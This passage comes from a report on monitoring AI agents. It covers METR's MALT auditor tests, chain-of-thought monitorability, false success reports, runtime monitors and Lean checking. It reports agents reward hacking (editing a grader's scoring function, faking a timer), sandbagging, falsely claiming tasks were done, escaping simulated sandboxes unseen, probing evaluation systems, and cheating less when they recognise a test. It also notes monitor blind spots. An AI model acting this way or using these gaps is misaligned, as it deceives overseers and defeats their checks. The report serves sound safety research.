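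Rejecting a cheat did not always stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw it also cheated. Most of the evidence suggests that agents learned how to cheat from the record and also took it as a sign that cheating was allowed. Agents copied the same code far more often when it was marked accepted than when it was marked rejected, but many copied it either way.

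Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But warnings from other agents could prevent cheating. In smaller teams with one cheater and no record showing the cheat as accepted, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, compared with 12 after one honest agent posted a warning and 2 after two warnings. When the record did show the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

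Most of these experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and one kind of task. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The agents were doing the work rather than checking it, so the rates may not carry over to monitors. Still, a checker that reads an earlier verdict before giving its own is in a similar position to an agent that reads "accepted" beside a teammate's code. An operator can avoid this risk by collecting every verdict before any checker sees another's. If a second monitor would otherwise see only flagged items, the operator can mix in some unflagged ones without saying which are which.

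### When a second provider's model is worth its cost

Monitors that make some of the same mistakes can still catch many errors between them. If two monitors each miss 10% of 1,000 bad transcripts and their misses have correlation r, the joint-failure formula from "Twenty-seven independently written programs that failed together" gives a joint miss rate of 0.1² + r × 0.1 × 0.9. The table applies this formula to correlations measured within and between model families. The studies behind these correlations measured all errors rather than misses alone, so the results are only a rough guide.

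| Source of the correlations | Same family | Different families | Missed by both, same family | Missed by both, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthAVE | 0.53 | 0.34 | 58 | 41 |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 | 58 | 51 |
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 | 49 | 45 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 | 46 | 44 |

Out of 1,000 transcripts, one monitor would miss 100, and two independent monitors would miss 10. Adding a second model from another family cuts the misses by about half. A second model from the same family achieves most of that reduction, and using a different family instead catches only another 2 to 17 transcripts. The advantage of a different family is largest for *SynthAVE*, where some of the same-family judges appear to have been one model with different prompts.

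Whether a second monitor is worth adding depends heavily on the share of transcripts that are bad. In the earlier example, 1,000 of 1,000,000 transcripts are bad and each monitor flags 5% of the good ones. Under the either-flags rule, with Kohli's correlation of 0.39 for both kinds of error, a second monitor would have to read about 949,000 transcripts to catch 55 more bad ones. It would also add about 29,000 false flags, which would take 2,400 hours to review at five minutes each, or about 44 hours for each additional bad transcript caught. If one transcript in ten were bad, each additional catch would require roughly a hundredth as much reading and review.

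A model from another provider is most worth adding when the existing monitor belongs to the same family as the model it watches, as can happen when an analyst model investigates an incident (see "METR's use of AI agents to investigate the Hugging Face incident"). The added model reduces the monitor's bias towards accepting familiar mistakes. It should be about as capable as the existing monitor. In Chen's tests, a varied group of models beat repeated runs of one model when the models were of similar quality, but combining models rarely beat the best one available.

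A team that has not yet tuned its first monitor's prompt should probably do that before paying for a second model. If the errors come from missing evidence, the team should give the monitor another record instead. A trial on past transcripts can show whether a second model catches enough of the first one's misses to be useful, but measuring the benefit of changing provider takes a large trial. Based on the SynthAVE correlations, two models would both miss about 12 of 200 bad transcripts if they came from the same family and about 8 if they came from different families, and that difference could easily be chance.

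## AI auditors reading the records of AI agents

People often call a monitor that reads the record of a finished run an auditor. To find out what an auditor misses, a team needs transcripts that people have labelled. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had begun using language models to look for cheating in its own tests, but had no labelled transcripts to check their results against. It therefore built MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), a set of 10,919 transcripts in which 21 models attempt 403 tasks, mostly in software and research (METR, 2025).

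### Natural and prompted misbehaviour

METR first searched runs from its earlier evaluations for anomalous scores and for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and had a model pick out further candidates. People then reviewed every run labelled as misbehaviour. This produced 171 natural examples, in which nobody had told the model to misbehave. In 98 of them the model was reward hacking, and OpenAI's o3 accounted for 44 of those. One agent, asked to speed up a script that trains a model, skipped the training and submitted the original model as the result. In another 32 runs, the model gave up with plenty of resources left.

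The search found no clear natural case of sandbagging, in which a model hides an ability by deliberately performing worse than it can. METR therefore instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag in 1,505 runs.

| Instruction to the model | Runs |
|---|---|
| Sabotage the task | 445 |
| Refuse certain tasks | 419 |
| Work out what kind of task it is before deciding how to behave | 268 |
| Solve only part of the problem | 223 |
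| Perform like a weaker model | 150 |

The model often mentioned these instructions in its reasoning, which would have made the auditor's job too easy. METR had another model edit the reasoning so that, for example, "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task". It put the reasoning from every run through the same procedure so that the auditor could not identify the prompted runs by traces of editing.

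The set also needed harmless runs. People confirmed 1,014, and METR presumed that another 8,229 were harmless. It estimated that 6% of those presumed labels were wrong, or about 490 runs, which is nearly three times the number of natural examples it had found. Correctly flagging these runs would have looked like raising false alarms, so METR scored auditors only on the reviewed runs.

### Results at a 5% false-alarm rate

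Each auditor received a transcript in pieces, with the first five messages repeated with each piece for context. It gave a score from 0 to 10 for either reward hacking or sandbagging, along with a reason. METR also tried asking for several yes-or-no votes and using the share of yes votes as the score, but this method was much more expensive and did not work meaningfully better than a single score.

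METR compared auditors at a false-alarm rate of 5% because its staff could review about that share of runs during an evaluation. The best auditors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging, with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.91. GPT-5 did best overall. Auditors based on Claude models did rather poorly, and METR suspects this was because it used one unrefined prompt for every model. The 87% figure is based on only 98 reward-hacking runs, so it has a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

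A year later, Hall and Thompson's *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026) repeated the test with GPT-5, GPT-5 nano and three newer models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At the same false-alarm rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools' summary of the re-test, *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, reports that GPT-5 caught 98% of the reward hacking and that catch rates for sandbagging ranged from 71% to 81%.

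GPT-5 may have improved on the earlier result because METR had run the earlier auditor without its reasoning mode. A year of progress in auditors made almost no difference to detecting sandbagging, possibly because the remaining cases leave little evidence in the transcript for even a very good reader to find.

Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to classify the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspected that a different prompt would have worked, but kept METR's prompt so that the results stayed comparable. An operator has to count a refusal as an unchecked transcript, because a program that treats a missing score as zero will pass the run as clean. The transcripts an auditor refuses to classify may also be the most alarming ones.

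### What the auditors caught and missed

In one run that every auditor caught, o3 was assigned to build a system for solving programming-contest problems. It found that its code and the grader shared a software library, and edited the library's scoring function so that every answer passed. According to Hall and Thompson, it also wrote that the official scorer would now count every submission as correct.

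In the original test, o4-mini missed a very similar run. The agent was supposed to make a program faster, but instead changed the clock that the scorer used, so the program appeared a thousand times faster than it was. The agent called the change a "performance trick" in a code comment. The auditor gave the run a score of 0 and wrote that the agent had improved the program without manipulating any timers. During an evaluation of GPT-5, METR also found, by other means, a few obvious cases of reward hacking that its auditors had missed.

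Auditors nearly always gave a score of 0 or 10, although GPT-5 used the scores in between more than the others did. If nearly every flagged run has a score of 10, a team with less time can't shorten the list by raising the threshold. MALT is also too small to measure how an auditor performs at very low false-alarm rates. At a rate of 0.2%, which the small review team in the earlier example could handle, an auditor would flag only two of the 1,014 harmless runs.

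The false-alarm rate might also differ for other agents, since Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 988 of those 1,014 runs. Another model's ordinary work could look more suspicious. When METR added runs with other kinds of misbehaviour, auditors looking for reward hacking flagged many of them. These flags counted as false alarms, though a reviewer would probably want to see those runs.

The sandbagging results deserve less confidence than the reward-hacking results. The prompted examples of sandbagging were often obvious, whereas a model that was really hiding an ability could look just like a weaker model. METR thinks detecting this might require comparing a model's performance across many tasks, and advises against relying on transcripts.

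### Counting a behaviour without finding every case

An auditor that misses a fifth of the bad runs can still give a good estimate of how many there are. If c is the catch rate, f the false-alarm rate and F the share of all transcripts that the auditor flags, then:

base rate = (F − f) ÷ (c − f)

Suppose an auditor with a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5% reads 10,000 transcripts and flags 800 of them, or 8%. The base rate of bad runs is then (0.08 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05), or 4%, which is about 400 runs. The auditor caught 320 of them, missed 80 and raised 480 false alarms. OpenTools gives the same ratio for the re-test, with 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. With a lower base rate, there would be many more false alarms per real catch (see "What a monitor over a language model does").

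Nobody has to read a transcript to arrive at the 4%, but reviewing the 800 flags would take about 67 hours at five minutes each. Finding the 80 missed runs would mean reading the other 9,200 transcripts, which would take another 767 hours, and only one in 115 would be bad. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are extremely useful for estimating how common a behaviour is, but that the models they tested don't seem feasible where an operator has to catch nearly every case.

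The estimate depends on knowing the two error rates. If the auditor's false-alarm rate is measured at 5% on 1,014 harmless runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3.7% to 6.3%, so the base rate in the example could be between 2.3% and 5.6%. The method fails for rare behaviour. If one run in a thousand were bad, the auditor would flag 5.08% of transcripts, which nobody could distinguish from the 5% it would flag if all were harmless.

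If reviewers read a random sample of the flags, the team can estimate the number of bad runs without knowing the false-alarm rate. If 40% of the sample is bad, the 800 flags contain about 320 bad runs. Dividing by the catch rate of 80% gives a total of 400, but if the real catch rate is 50%, the total is 640. A team that doesn't trust its catch rate can still report the 320 as a minimum. AISI presents the counts from its own cheating monitor as lower bounds, even though it tested the monitor on cases that people had found by hand.

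Catch rates measured on MALT probably overstate how often an AI auditor would catch reward hacking, because reward-hacking runs with ordinary scores and no telltale words were less likely to get into the dataset and are probably also harder for an auditor to recognise.

Even an accurate estimate of how often models cheat is not enough for some purposes. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, a configuration error made the task impossible. The model kept trying to cheat until it ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach the institute's evaluation systems. A security alert revealed the attempt, which did no damage. A team responsible for those systems needs to know about that run, even if the overall rate of cheating is low.

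### What the auditor should read

In *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI researchers measured how much an auditor can learn from different parts of a transcript. They used three kinds of test, each with its own way of establishing the right answer.

An intervention test changes one thing in the prompt and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. For example, the test might add that a professor thinks the answer is D. The auditor is then asked whether this hint influenced the model. The model sometimes chooses D without the hint, so nobody can tell whether the hint caused a particular D answer. But if the model chooses D 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it, the hint must be responsible for at least 60 of every 85 D answers given with the hint, or 71%. An auditor gets the maximum score for its catch rate if it reports an influence in at least 71% of these answers.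 Other tests used more natural changes, such as adding a patient's own opinion to a medical case.

Process tests use problems with only a few known solution methods. Experts listed the theorems each method requires. If the model answers correctly, it almost certainly used one of these methods, and the auditor has to find that method in the transcript.

In an outcome-property test, the result shows what the model did. For example, if a programming task is impossible but the model's code passes all the tests, the model must have cheated, and the auditor has to notice the cheating.

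The researchers scored auditors by multiplying the catch rate by one minus the false-alarm rate. An auditor that guesses at random scores 0.25. By this measure, the best results in METR's test come to 0.83 for reward hacking and 0.74 for sandbagging. The score doesn't depend on the base rate, so it allows a fair comparison between a model that cheats often and one that rarely does. For the same reason, a team can't use it to predict the number of false alarms.

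OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that in almost every test, an auditor that read only the chain of thought did substantially better than one that read only the actions and final answer. Auditors that read all three generally did best. Longer reasoning also made a model easier to audit, so an operator can make auditing easier by running a smaller model with more reasoning instead of a larger model with less, though the smaller model is slightly less capable and this approach requires more computation.

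METR found that auditors who couldn't see an agent's reasoning were worse at finding sandbagging but almost as good at finding reward hacking. Most of this difference is probably because an agent that alters a scoring function has to do so in its code, where an auditor can see it, while a decision to give a deliberately wrong answer may appear only in the reasoning. METR also had few reward-hacking runs with visible reasoning, so it could have missed a modest effect.

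Reading a model's reasoning helps auditors less when misbehaviour takes no planning. One group of outcome-property tests gave the model broken tools or left out essential information, then checked whether it admitted that it could not do the task. In these tests, *Monitoring Monitorability* found false claims of success with no sign of dishonesty in the reasoning, since a model can say it has finished without elaborate thought. An outside record could expose such a claim (see "Checking an agent's claims against outside records").

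Reading more of the transcript can occasionally make an auditor worse. While monitoring the training of new models, the researchers found a few cases in which text in an agent's final response misled the auditor. They suggest studying auditors that read different parts of the transcript, and possibly combining them. Two such auditors could have different weaknesses even if they use the same model. All the auditors in the researchers' tests were OpenAI models, which they acknowledge may have inflated the results for OpenAI's agents.

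### Asking the agent about its run

If the transcript leaves doubts, the operator can question the agent. The OpenAI researchers added a question such as "Did you do something sketchy?" after the original prompt, reasoning and answer, and gave the auditor the model's new reasoning. On average across four OpenAI models, this improved detection, especially when the model's original reasoning was short. Asking the question several times and showing the auditor all the new reasoning improved detection further.

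Detection improved less when the auditor saw only the model's answer to the question, without the reasoning before it. OpenAI concludes that the models disclosed little in their answers and more in their chain of thought. The researchers tried only a small number of questions and consider the results preliminary.

An operator can save computation by questioning the agent only about flagged runs. This helps to sort true flags from false ones, but it can't find the runs the auditor missed. In the earlier example, finding some of the 80 missed runs would mean questioning the agent about all 9,200 unflagged runs, which uses computation instead of reviewers' time. The operator also needs access to the same model and the full original context, which may be gone by the time someone investigates an old run.

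### Newer models reveal less

An auditor can read only what the agent has written down. In May 2026, Taylor and colleagues warned that changes in AI models could make this record less informative. By December, AISI had tested several of the relevant properties in models awaiting release, and Taylor and colleagues reported that many of the properties were weakening, some faster than expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main measurements.

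Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model AISI had previously tested could do this with problems that would take longer than about six minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider range of tasks and found a similar figure, probably 15 to 40 minutes, though the tasks were almost too easy to allow a confident estimate. Its authors had previously predicted that models would not reach 30 minutes until the end of the decade.

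A process test assumes that a correct answer to a hard problem should come with a visible method. A model's ability to solve such problems without writing out its reasoning weakens this assumption, although the model will not necessarily leave out its reasoning in ordinary use. An auditor can therefore conclude less from finding no suspicious reasoning in a short task.

Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and gave no figure for how often models do this in practice.

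In another test, the monitor read only the agent's actions. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped the least protected simulated environment without an alert in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to make an attempt in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of all its runs. The monitor caught nearly all the cases that required the most complex actions. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for behaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trends will reverse by themselves.

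OpenAI's own tests also found a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought [CoT] monitorability" in GPT-6 Astra compared with previous models, according to OpenAI documentation quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. In 2025, *Monitoring Monitorability* had reported that reinforcement learning, the training that teaches models to reason, did not meaningfully reduce monitorability. That finding came from two training runs, and the paper warned that it might not hold at a larger scale.

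The agents in MALT are older still, with none more recent than mid-2025. Hall and Thompson tested newer auditors on the same agents' transcripts, so their results show that auditors have improved, but not whether agents have become harder to audit. The 98% catch rate for reward hacking may hold fairly well for newer agents where the cheating appears in code. The sandbagging results and the gains from follow-up questions are less likely to hold, because they depend more on what a model writes in its reasoning.

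Newer models also recognise tests more often, which affects estimates of how common a behaviour is. AISI found that in one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. In a small experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that invited cheating. It cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% when the prompt described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same description made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which had rates of 57% and 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative. If the effect is real, even an auditor that made no errors could greatly underestimate cheating outside tests.

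A fall in the catch rate can also look like an improvement in behaviour. Suppose 4% of a new model's runs are bad, as in the earlier example, but the auditor now catches only 50% of them. It would flag 6.8% of all transcripts instead of 8%. A team that still assumed a catch rate of 80% would calculate a base rate of 2.4% and conclude that misbehaviour had fallen by 40%. To tell the difference, the team needs newly labelled transcripts from the new model, including bad runs that it found without the auditor.

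## Checking an agent's claims against outside records

An auditor that reads only a transcript (see "AI auditors reading the records of AI agents") can see that an agent reported a refund, but not whether the refund exists. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) compared agents' reports with the actual state of the systems the agents worked on. Advani calls a run a false success if the agent reports that the task is finished but the system's state shows that it isn't. A false success gives nobody a reason to check the work, whereas a crash or a refusal shows the customer that something went wrong.

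### How often agents reported work they had not done

Advani used two existing collections of test runs. The first has 9,876 runs of a customer-service test that Barres, Dong and colleagues introduced in *τ²-Bench* (2025). Agents from eight model families, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, served simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. A program marked a run as successful if the final state of the system matched what the task required.

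The agent failed in 1,730 runs. Advani counted a failed run as a false success if the closing message contained a phrase such as "successfully" or "has been" and no admission such as "I cannot". This gave 616 false successes and 753 honest failures. The other 361 messages contained both kinds of phrase or neither. A person who read 200 of the classified runs agreed with 91.5% of the labels.

The second collection comes from AppWorld, where coding agents carry out tasks in simulated apps for email, payments and music. At the end, the agent writes "success" or "fail" to a database, and a program tests whether the apps are in the right state, so the labels don't depend on anyone's reading of the agent's words. Advani left out two agent designs that never wrote "fail", as well as runs that ended without a status. That left 1,879 failed runs, and in 1,425 of them the agent had written "success".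 The same agents also wrote "success" in about 590 runs that did succeed, so about 71% of their success claims were false. The agents ran on old models, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.

| Setting | Failed runs | False successes, share of all failures | False successes, leaving out unclear messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone company | 442 | 3% | 4% |
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 54% |
| Shop | 895 | 47% | 63% |
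| AppWorld coding agents | 1,879 | 76% | 76% |

Part of the gap between customer service and coding arises because Advani's coding figure leaves out every run without a clear claim. The model also matters. In the customer-service runs, false successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. Qwen3-Max-Thinking often reasoned that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

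The rate at the phone company may be low because its customers can check the agent's claims. Barres and colleagues gave them 30 tools for operating and inspecting their own simulated phones. If the agent says that mobile data works again, the customer can look at the phone and reply that it doesn't. An airline customer in the test can't look up a reservation. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis, since only one of the three businesses had such customers and it produced only 15 false successes. Fixing a phone also differs from issuing a refund in other ways that could affect the rate.

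### When the record is wrong

A confident message at the end of a failed run can be true. The agent may have correctly reported one cancellation when the task required two, or the program that checks the final state may have wrongly marked the run as failed.

Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had three experts review 112 runs in which another model took the customer-service test. The experts disagreed with 11 of the program's verdicts, finding eight successes marked as failures and three failures marked as successes. In one run, a customer cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the remaining flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the program looked for "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. In another, the agent transferred a customer to a human without processing the two returns the customer had requested. The program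 marked this run as a success because it expected an unchanged database.

The eight runs wrongly marked as failures could be a large share of all the failures among the 112 runs. In Advani's data, 22% of the airline and shop runs counted as failures. At that rate, about 25 of the 112 runs would be marked as failures, about a third of them wrongly. Some of the 616 reports counted as false successes are therefore probably true reports that the program rejected.

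Other tests have similar faults. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) found problems in 28 of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, about a third of the total. One checker required a database file to stay byte-for-byte identical, which the instructions did not mention. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes a task that involved reading the battery level of a simulated computer that had no battery data.

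Vaghasiya and colleagues also built a test that first checks specific facts, such as whether a file exists, and uses an LLM judge only for qualities such as clear communication. The judge can't overrule a failed fact check. Experts agreed with 401 of the test's 420 verdicts, and it was too strict in the other 19. The tasks differed from those in the audited tests, so the results are not directly comparable.

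### Judges against word counts

In Advani's test, mentioned earlier, five LLM judges assessed whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks. The best combination of judge and prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without seeing the agent's closing message, reached an AUROC of only 0.64. Giving Sonnet the task's full specification, including the expected actions, did not help. The judges tended to believe confident messages. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how likely a run was to be complete, three of them rated runs with confident closing language 0.27 to 0.36 higher than runs with admissions of failure.

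A much simpler classifier did better, with an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data. It counts the words and pairs of neighbouring words in a transcript, gives less weight to those that appear in most transcripts, and learns from labelled runs which ones predict a false success. It takes about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for a judge.

Advani compared the classifier with the best judge at the same share of flagged runs, and so at the same amount of human review.

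| Runs flagged | Catch rate, classifier | Catch rate, judge | Precision, classifier | Precision, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 6% | 72% | 56% |
| 10% | 72% | 13% | 50% | 58% |
| 20% | 89% | 25% | 31% | 55% |

Advani concludes that the classifier finds four to eight times as many false successes as the judge. The gap remains large after adjusting for the difference in their samples. Nearly half of the runs in the judge's sample were false successes, compared with 7% in the classifier's, so even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of its sample would have caught only about a fifth of the false successes. At a base rate of 7%, the judge's results correspond to a catch rate of about 15% when it flags 10% of runs, still far below the classifier's 72%.

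A bigger problem is that the classifier's advantage would be smaller on new tasks. The catch rates in the table imply an AUROC above 0.9, which is consistent with the 0.94 it achieved when its training data included other runs of the same tasks.

On the AppWorld runs, a classifier that used the sequence of an agent's calls to the apps had an AUROC of 0.95, while the best judge had 0.54. This comparison means less than it seems to, because the classifier and the judges had different tasks. Every run in the comparison had failed, and the classifier only had to separate agents that claimed success from agents that admitted failure, which an operator can do without error by reading the status field. The judges had to decide whether the agent had completed its task, and the right answer was always no. A perfect judge would have had no reason to score one group above the other, so its AUROC would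 have been 0.5. Advani did not test whether the classifier could separate false claims of success from true ones in AppWorld.

In the AppWorld runs, agents had often read data repeatedly without changing anything before they made a false claim. This suggests a simple check that doesn't need a model. If a task requires a payment, for example, a program can flag the run when the log contains no successful payment call.

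### Would the classifiers work on new tasks?

The customer-service classifier worked well on new models but less well on new subjects. When Advani left one model family out of the training data and tested the classifier on it, the average AUROC was 0.91. A classifier trained on airline runs and tested on shop runs, or the reverse, scored between 0.66 and 0.70, depending on the type of classifier. It had learned the vocabulary of one business, including phrases such as "refund of" that are little help where customers don't ask for refunds.

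Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new business raised the simplest classifier to between 0.79 and 0.83. A more complex one got worse, probably because it overfitted the few new examples. A team that moves its agents to new work therefore has to establish what actually happened in 100 to 200 runs before it can rely on word counts. If it can check every run against the database, it doesn't need the classifier. Word counts are useful when such checks are possible but too slow or expensive to apply to every run. Advani recommends them for deciding which runs to review, and direct checks of the system's state where more is at stake.

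Detectors based on a model's activations may carry over to new types of task better than those based on its vocabulary. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks they could not complete as instructed, for example because a file was missing. Any report of completion was therefore false, so people could label the runs by reading only the final reports. An activation probe trained on these labelled runs and on successful ones beat the best LLM judge by 0.086 in AUROC on average, and it also worked on types of task left out of its training. Prompting the agent to check its evidence again when the probe's score was high reduced false reports by 40.6%. The three models tested had at most 14 billion parameters.

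### Comparing a monitor with random abstention

A monitor can also withhold an answer instead of sending it for review. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested a runtime monitor that withholds the agent's answer after a second failed tool call or if the answer contains a number that no tool returned. The monitor makes no model calls and takes about seven microseconds per run.

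With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the monitor reduced the share of tasks with a wrong answer from 55.8% to 32.8%. But it did so by abstaining on 33.5% of tasks, and withholding answers at random would also have removed some wrong ones. If a share e of all answers is wrong and a monitor withholds a random share a, then

wrong answers still delivered = e × (1 − a)

For GPT-4o-mini this is 55.8% × 0.665, or 37.1%. So almost 19 of the 23 percentage points came from abstaining often, and only about four from choosing which answers to withhold.

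| Agent | Tasks with no answer | Wrong without monitor | Wrong with monitor | Wrong with random abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.5% | 55.8% | 32.8% | 37.1% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 13.3% | 43.0% | 39.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.0% | 45.0% | 37.0% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.3% | 55.3% | 31.3% | 24.7% |

The monitor reduced wrong answers for every agent in the table, but for three of the four it did no better than chance. With Qwen2.5-7B, only 30% of the answers it let through were right, compared with 45% without the monitor. For GPT-4o-mini, the rule about failed calls was useful, since 85% of the answers it withheld were wrong, but the rule about numbers was harmful. Only 24% of the answers that rule withheld were wrong, partly because it flagged list numbering and parts of dates as invented figures.

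Every monitor needs to be compared with random flagging, because withholding or flagging more items always improves some of its results. Flagging 30% of runs at random catches, on average, 30% of the bad ones. A monitor's flags are informative only if a flagged item is more likely to be bad than one picked at random (precision is higher than the base rate). An evaluation that reports only a fall in errors or a high catch rate doesn't show whether the monitor meets this condition.

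Even the small advantage for GPT-4o-mini depended on lenient marking. The benchmark's reference texts only described tasks, as in "Weather analysis for Mumbai", without giving correct values, and a program accepted any answer that shared certain words with the description. Gurram replaced this program with a validator that recomputes what the simulated tools should have returned, then checks the agent's calls, their effects and the values in the answer. The monitor had abstained on 186 of the 475 tasks the validator could check. The unmonitored agent had answered 100 of those 186 wrongly, whereas the same number of tasks chosen at random would be expected to include 130 wrong answers. Differences between the two runs may explain some of this shortfall, but the result provides no evidence that the monitor helps. Gurram has withdrawn an earlier claim that the monitor reduces errors in every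 model that calls tools.

The validator also detected invented work. Word matching scored Gemini 2.0 Flash as right 63.4% of the time, while the validator scored it as right 5.6% of the time. In 94% of its runs, the model wrote an answer without running any tool. A log of tool calls is enough to detect this, but a successful call in the log doesn't show that the answer is right. When Gurram secretly replaced one value in an agent's first call, such as London with Manchester, the share of wrong answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. An operator therefore has to compare each call's details with the user's request.

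### Giving the monitor the correct answer

A high catch rate was just as misleading in a test of physics solutions. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) used eight models as monitors. One of them, DeepSeek V4 Flash, caught 97% of the solutions with errors but also flagged 92% of those without.

GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered the same 79 difficult physics questions in numbered steps, which gave 237 solutions. Physicists read most of the solutions, and two AI models debated all of them in a separate review. The lead author then settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. In the end, 130 solutions were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite an error in the reasoning. The last group resembles reward hacking because the result looks fine and only the process is faulty.

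Each monitor had to say whether a solution contained an error and where the first one was. When the monitors also received the correct answer, their average balanced accuracy (the mean of the catch rate and the share of sound solutions they passed) rose from 0.64 to 0.80. They caught more errors only in solutions with a wrong final answer, where their catch rate rose by 30 percentage points. On solutions with a right answer but faulty reasoning, it fell from 52% to 44%, though with only 24 such solutions, the fall could be chance. A program that only compared final answers would have had a balanced accuracy of 0.89, higher than the monitors' average, even though it would have missed all 24 of these solutions.

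Yeadon and colleagues then showed seven of the monitors the same flawed solutions, but presented each solution's own wrong answer as the correct one. The share of solutions they flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true answer and 39 points lower than with no answer. In 177 cases, a monitor with no answer to compare had correctly located the first error. When given the false answer, it passed 98 of those solutions as sound. Stronger monitors were also affected, with Claude Fable 5 going from flagging 83% to 19%. When a false answer contradicted a sound solution, the monitors flagged many more sound solutions, and in 83% of the new flags they blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning.

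This second experiment is the stronger evidence because only the supplied answer changed. False reference answers also occur by accident. Of 99 questions the researchers examined closely, 16 had an official answer that was wrong or made no physical sense.

The missed errors in the 24 solutions were mostly harmless. In eight, the model had corrected the error or abandoned the attempt that contained it, and the argument for the answer failed in only two. When the reasoning matters, an operator can have a program compare the final answers with the reference and have the monitor check the reasoning without seeing the reference.

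### Computer-checked proofs

Server records can contradict an agent's account of when it acted (see "METR's use of AI agents to investigate the Hugging Face incident"), but they can't show whether an argument is valid. A proof checker can do that for mathematics and some software. With Lean, the author writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules. The kernel rejects an invalid step however convincing it looks and whoever wrote it. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes an AI that translated the compression program zlib into Lean and then proved the code correct for every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs someone tries.

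The kernel is also a program, and Lean has had a bug that affected its soundness, the property that it accepts only valid proofs. Lean's proofs can be exported, so a second checker written by other programmers can examine them. The two checkers might share an error, as the programs of 1986 did, but an invalid proof would have to exploit it in both to be accepted. A reader should also check that the proof contains neither "sorry", Lean's marker for a missing step, nor extra axioms, which would let the author assume what was to be proved.

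A proof that passes all these checks establishes only the theorem as written in Lean. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the code for around 38 of 290 theorems does not state their papers' main results, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper, so the code does not establish the conjecture.

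A Lean proof may also differ from the written proof it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up. The Lean theorem still holds, but checking it in Lean does not validate the written argument. The paper also proves that no program can resolve every possible ambiguity in mathematical writing, though a mathematician can still check a particular statement.

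Lecture notes from MIT (2026) describe the remaining danger as "specification risk", the risk that a formal statement differs from what its author intended. A person has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, then decide whether it matches the author's intent. For example, if a theorem about a compression program required only that decompressing a compressed file restore the original, a program that left every file unchanged would satisfy it.

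## OpenAI's layered monitoring of its own agents

No tool can prove that an AI agent followed its instructions during hours of work on a company's computers, so developers rely on monitors that can be wrong, and some now run several in sequence. OpenAI publicly described its own sequence on October 29, 2026. Four automated layers, numbered 0 to 3, examine what its agents do before people respond.

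### The single reviewer of March 2026

Seven months earlier, OpenAI had described a simpler system for the coding agents its staff used. The main monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of the company's most powerful models. It read everything an agent had seen and done, including tool calls and chain of thought, and sent the more serious cases to people within 30 minutes. It covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. Other monitors, including older models, also read each run.

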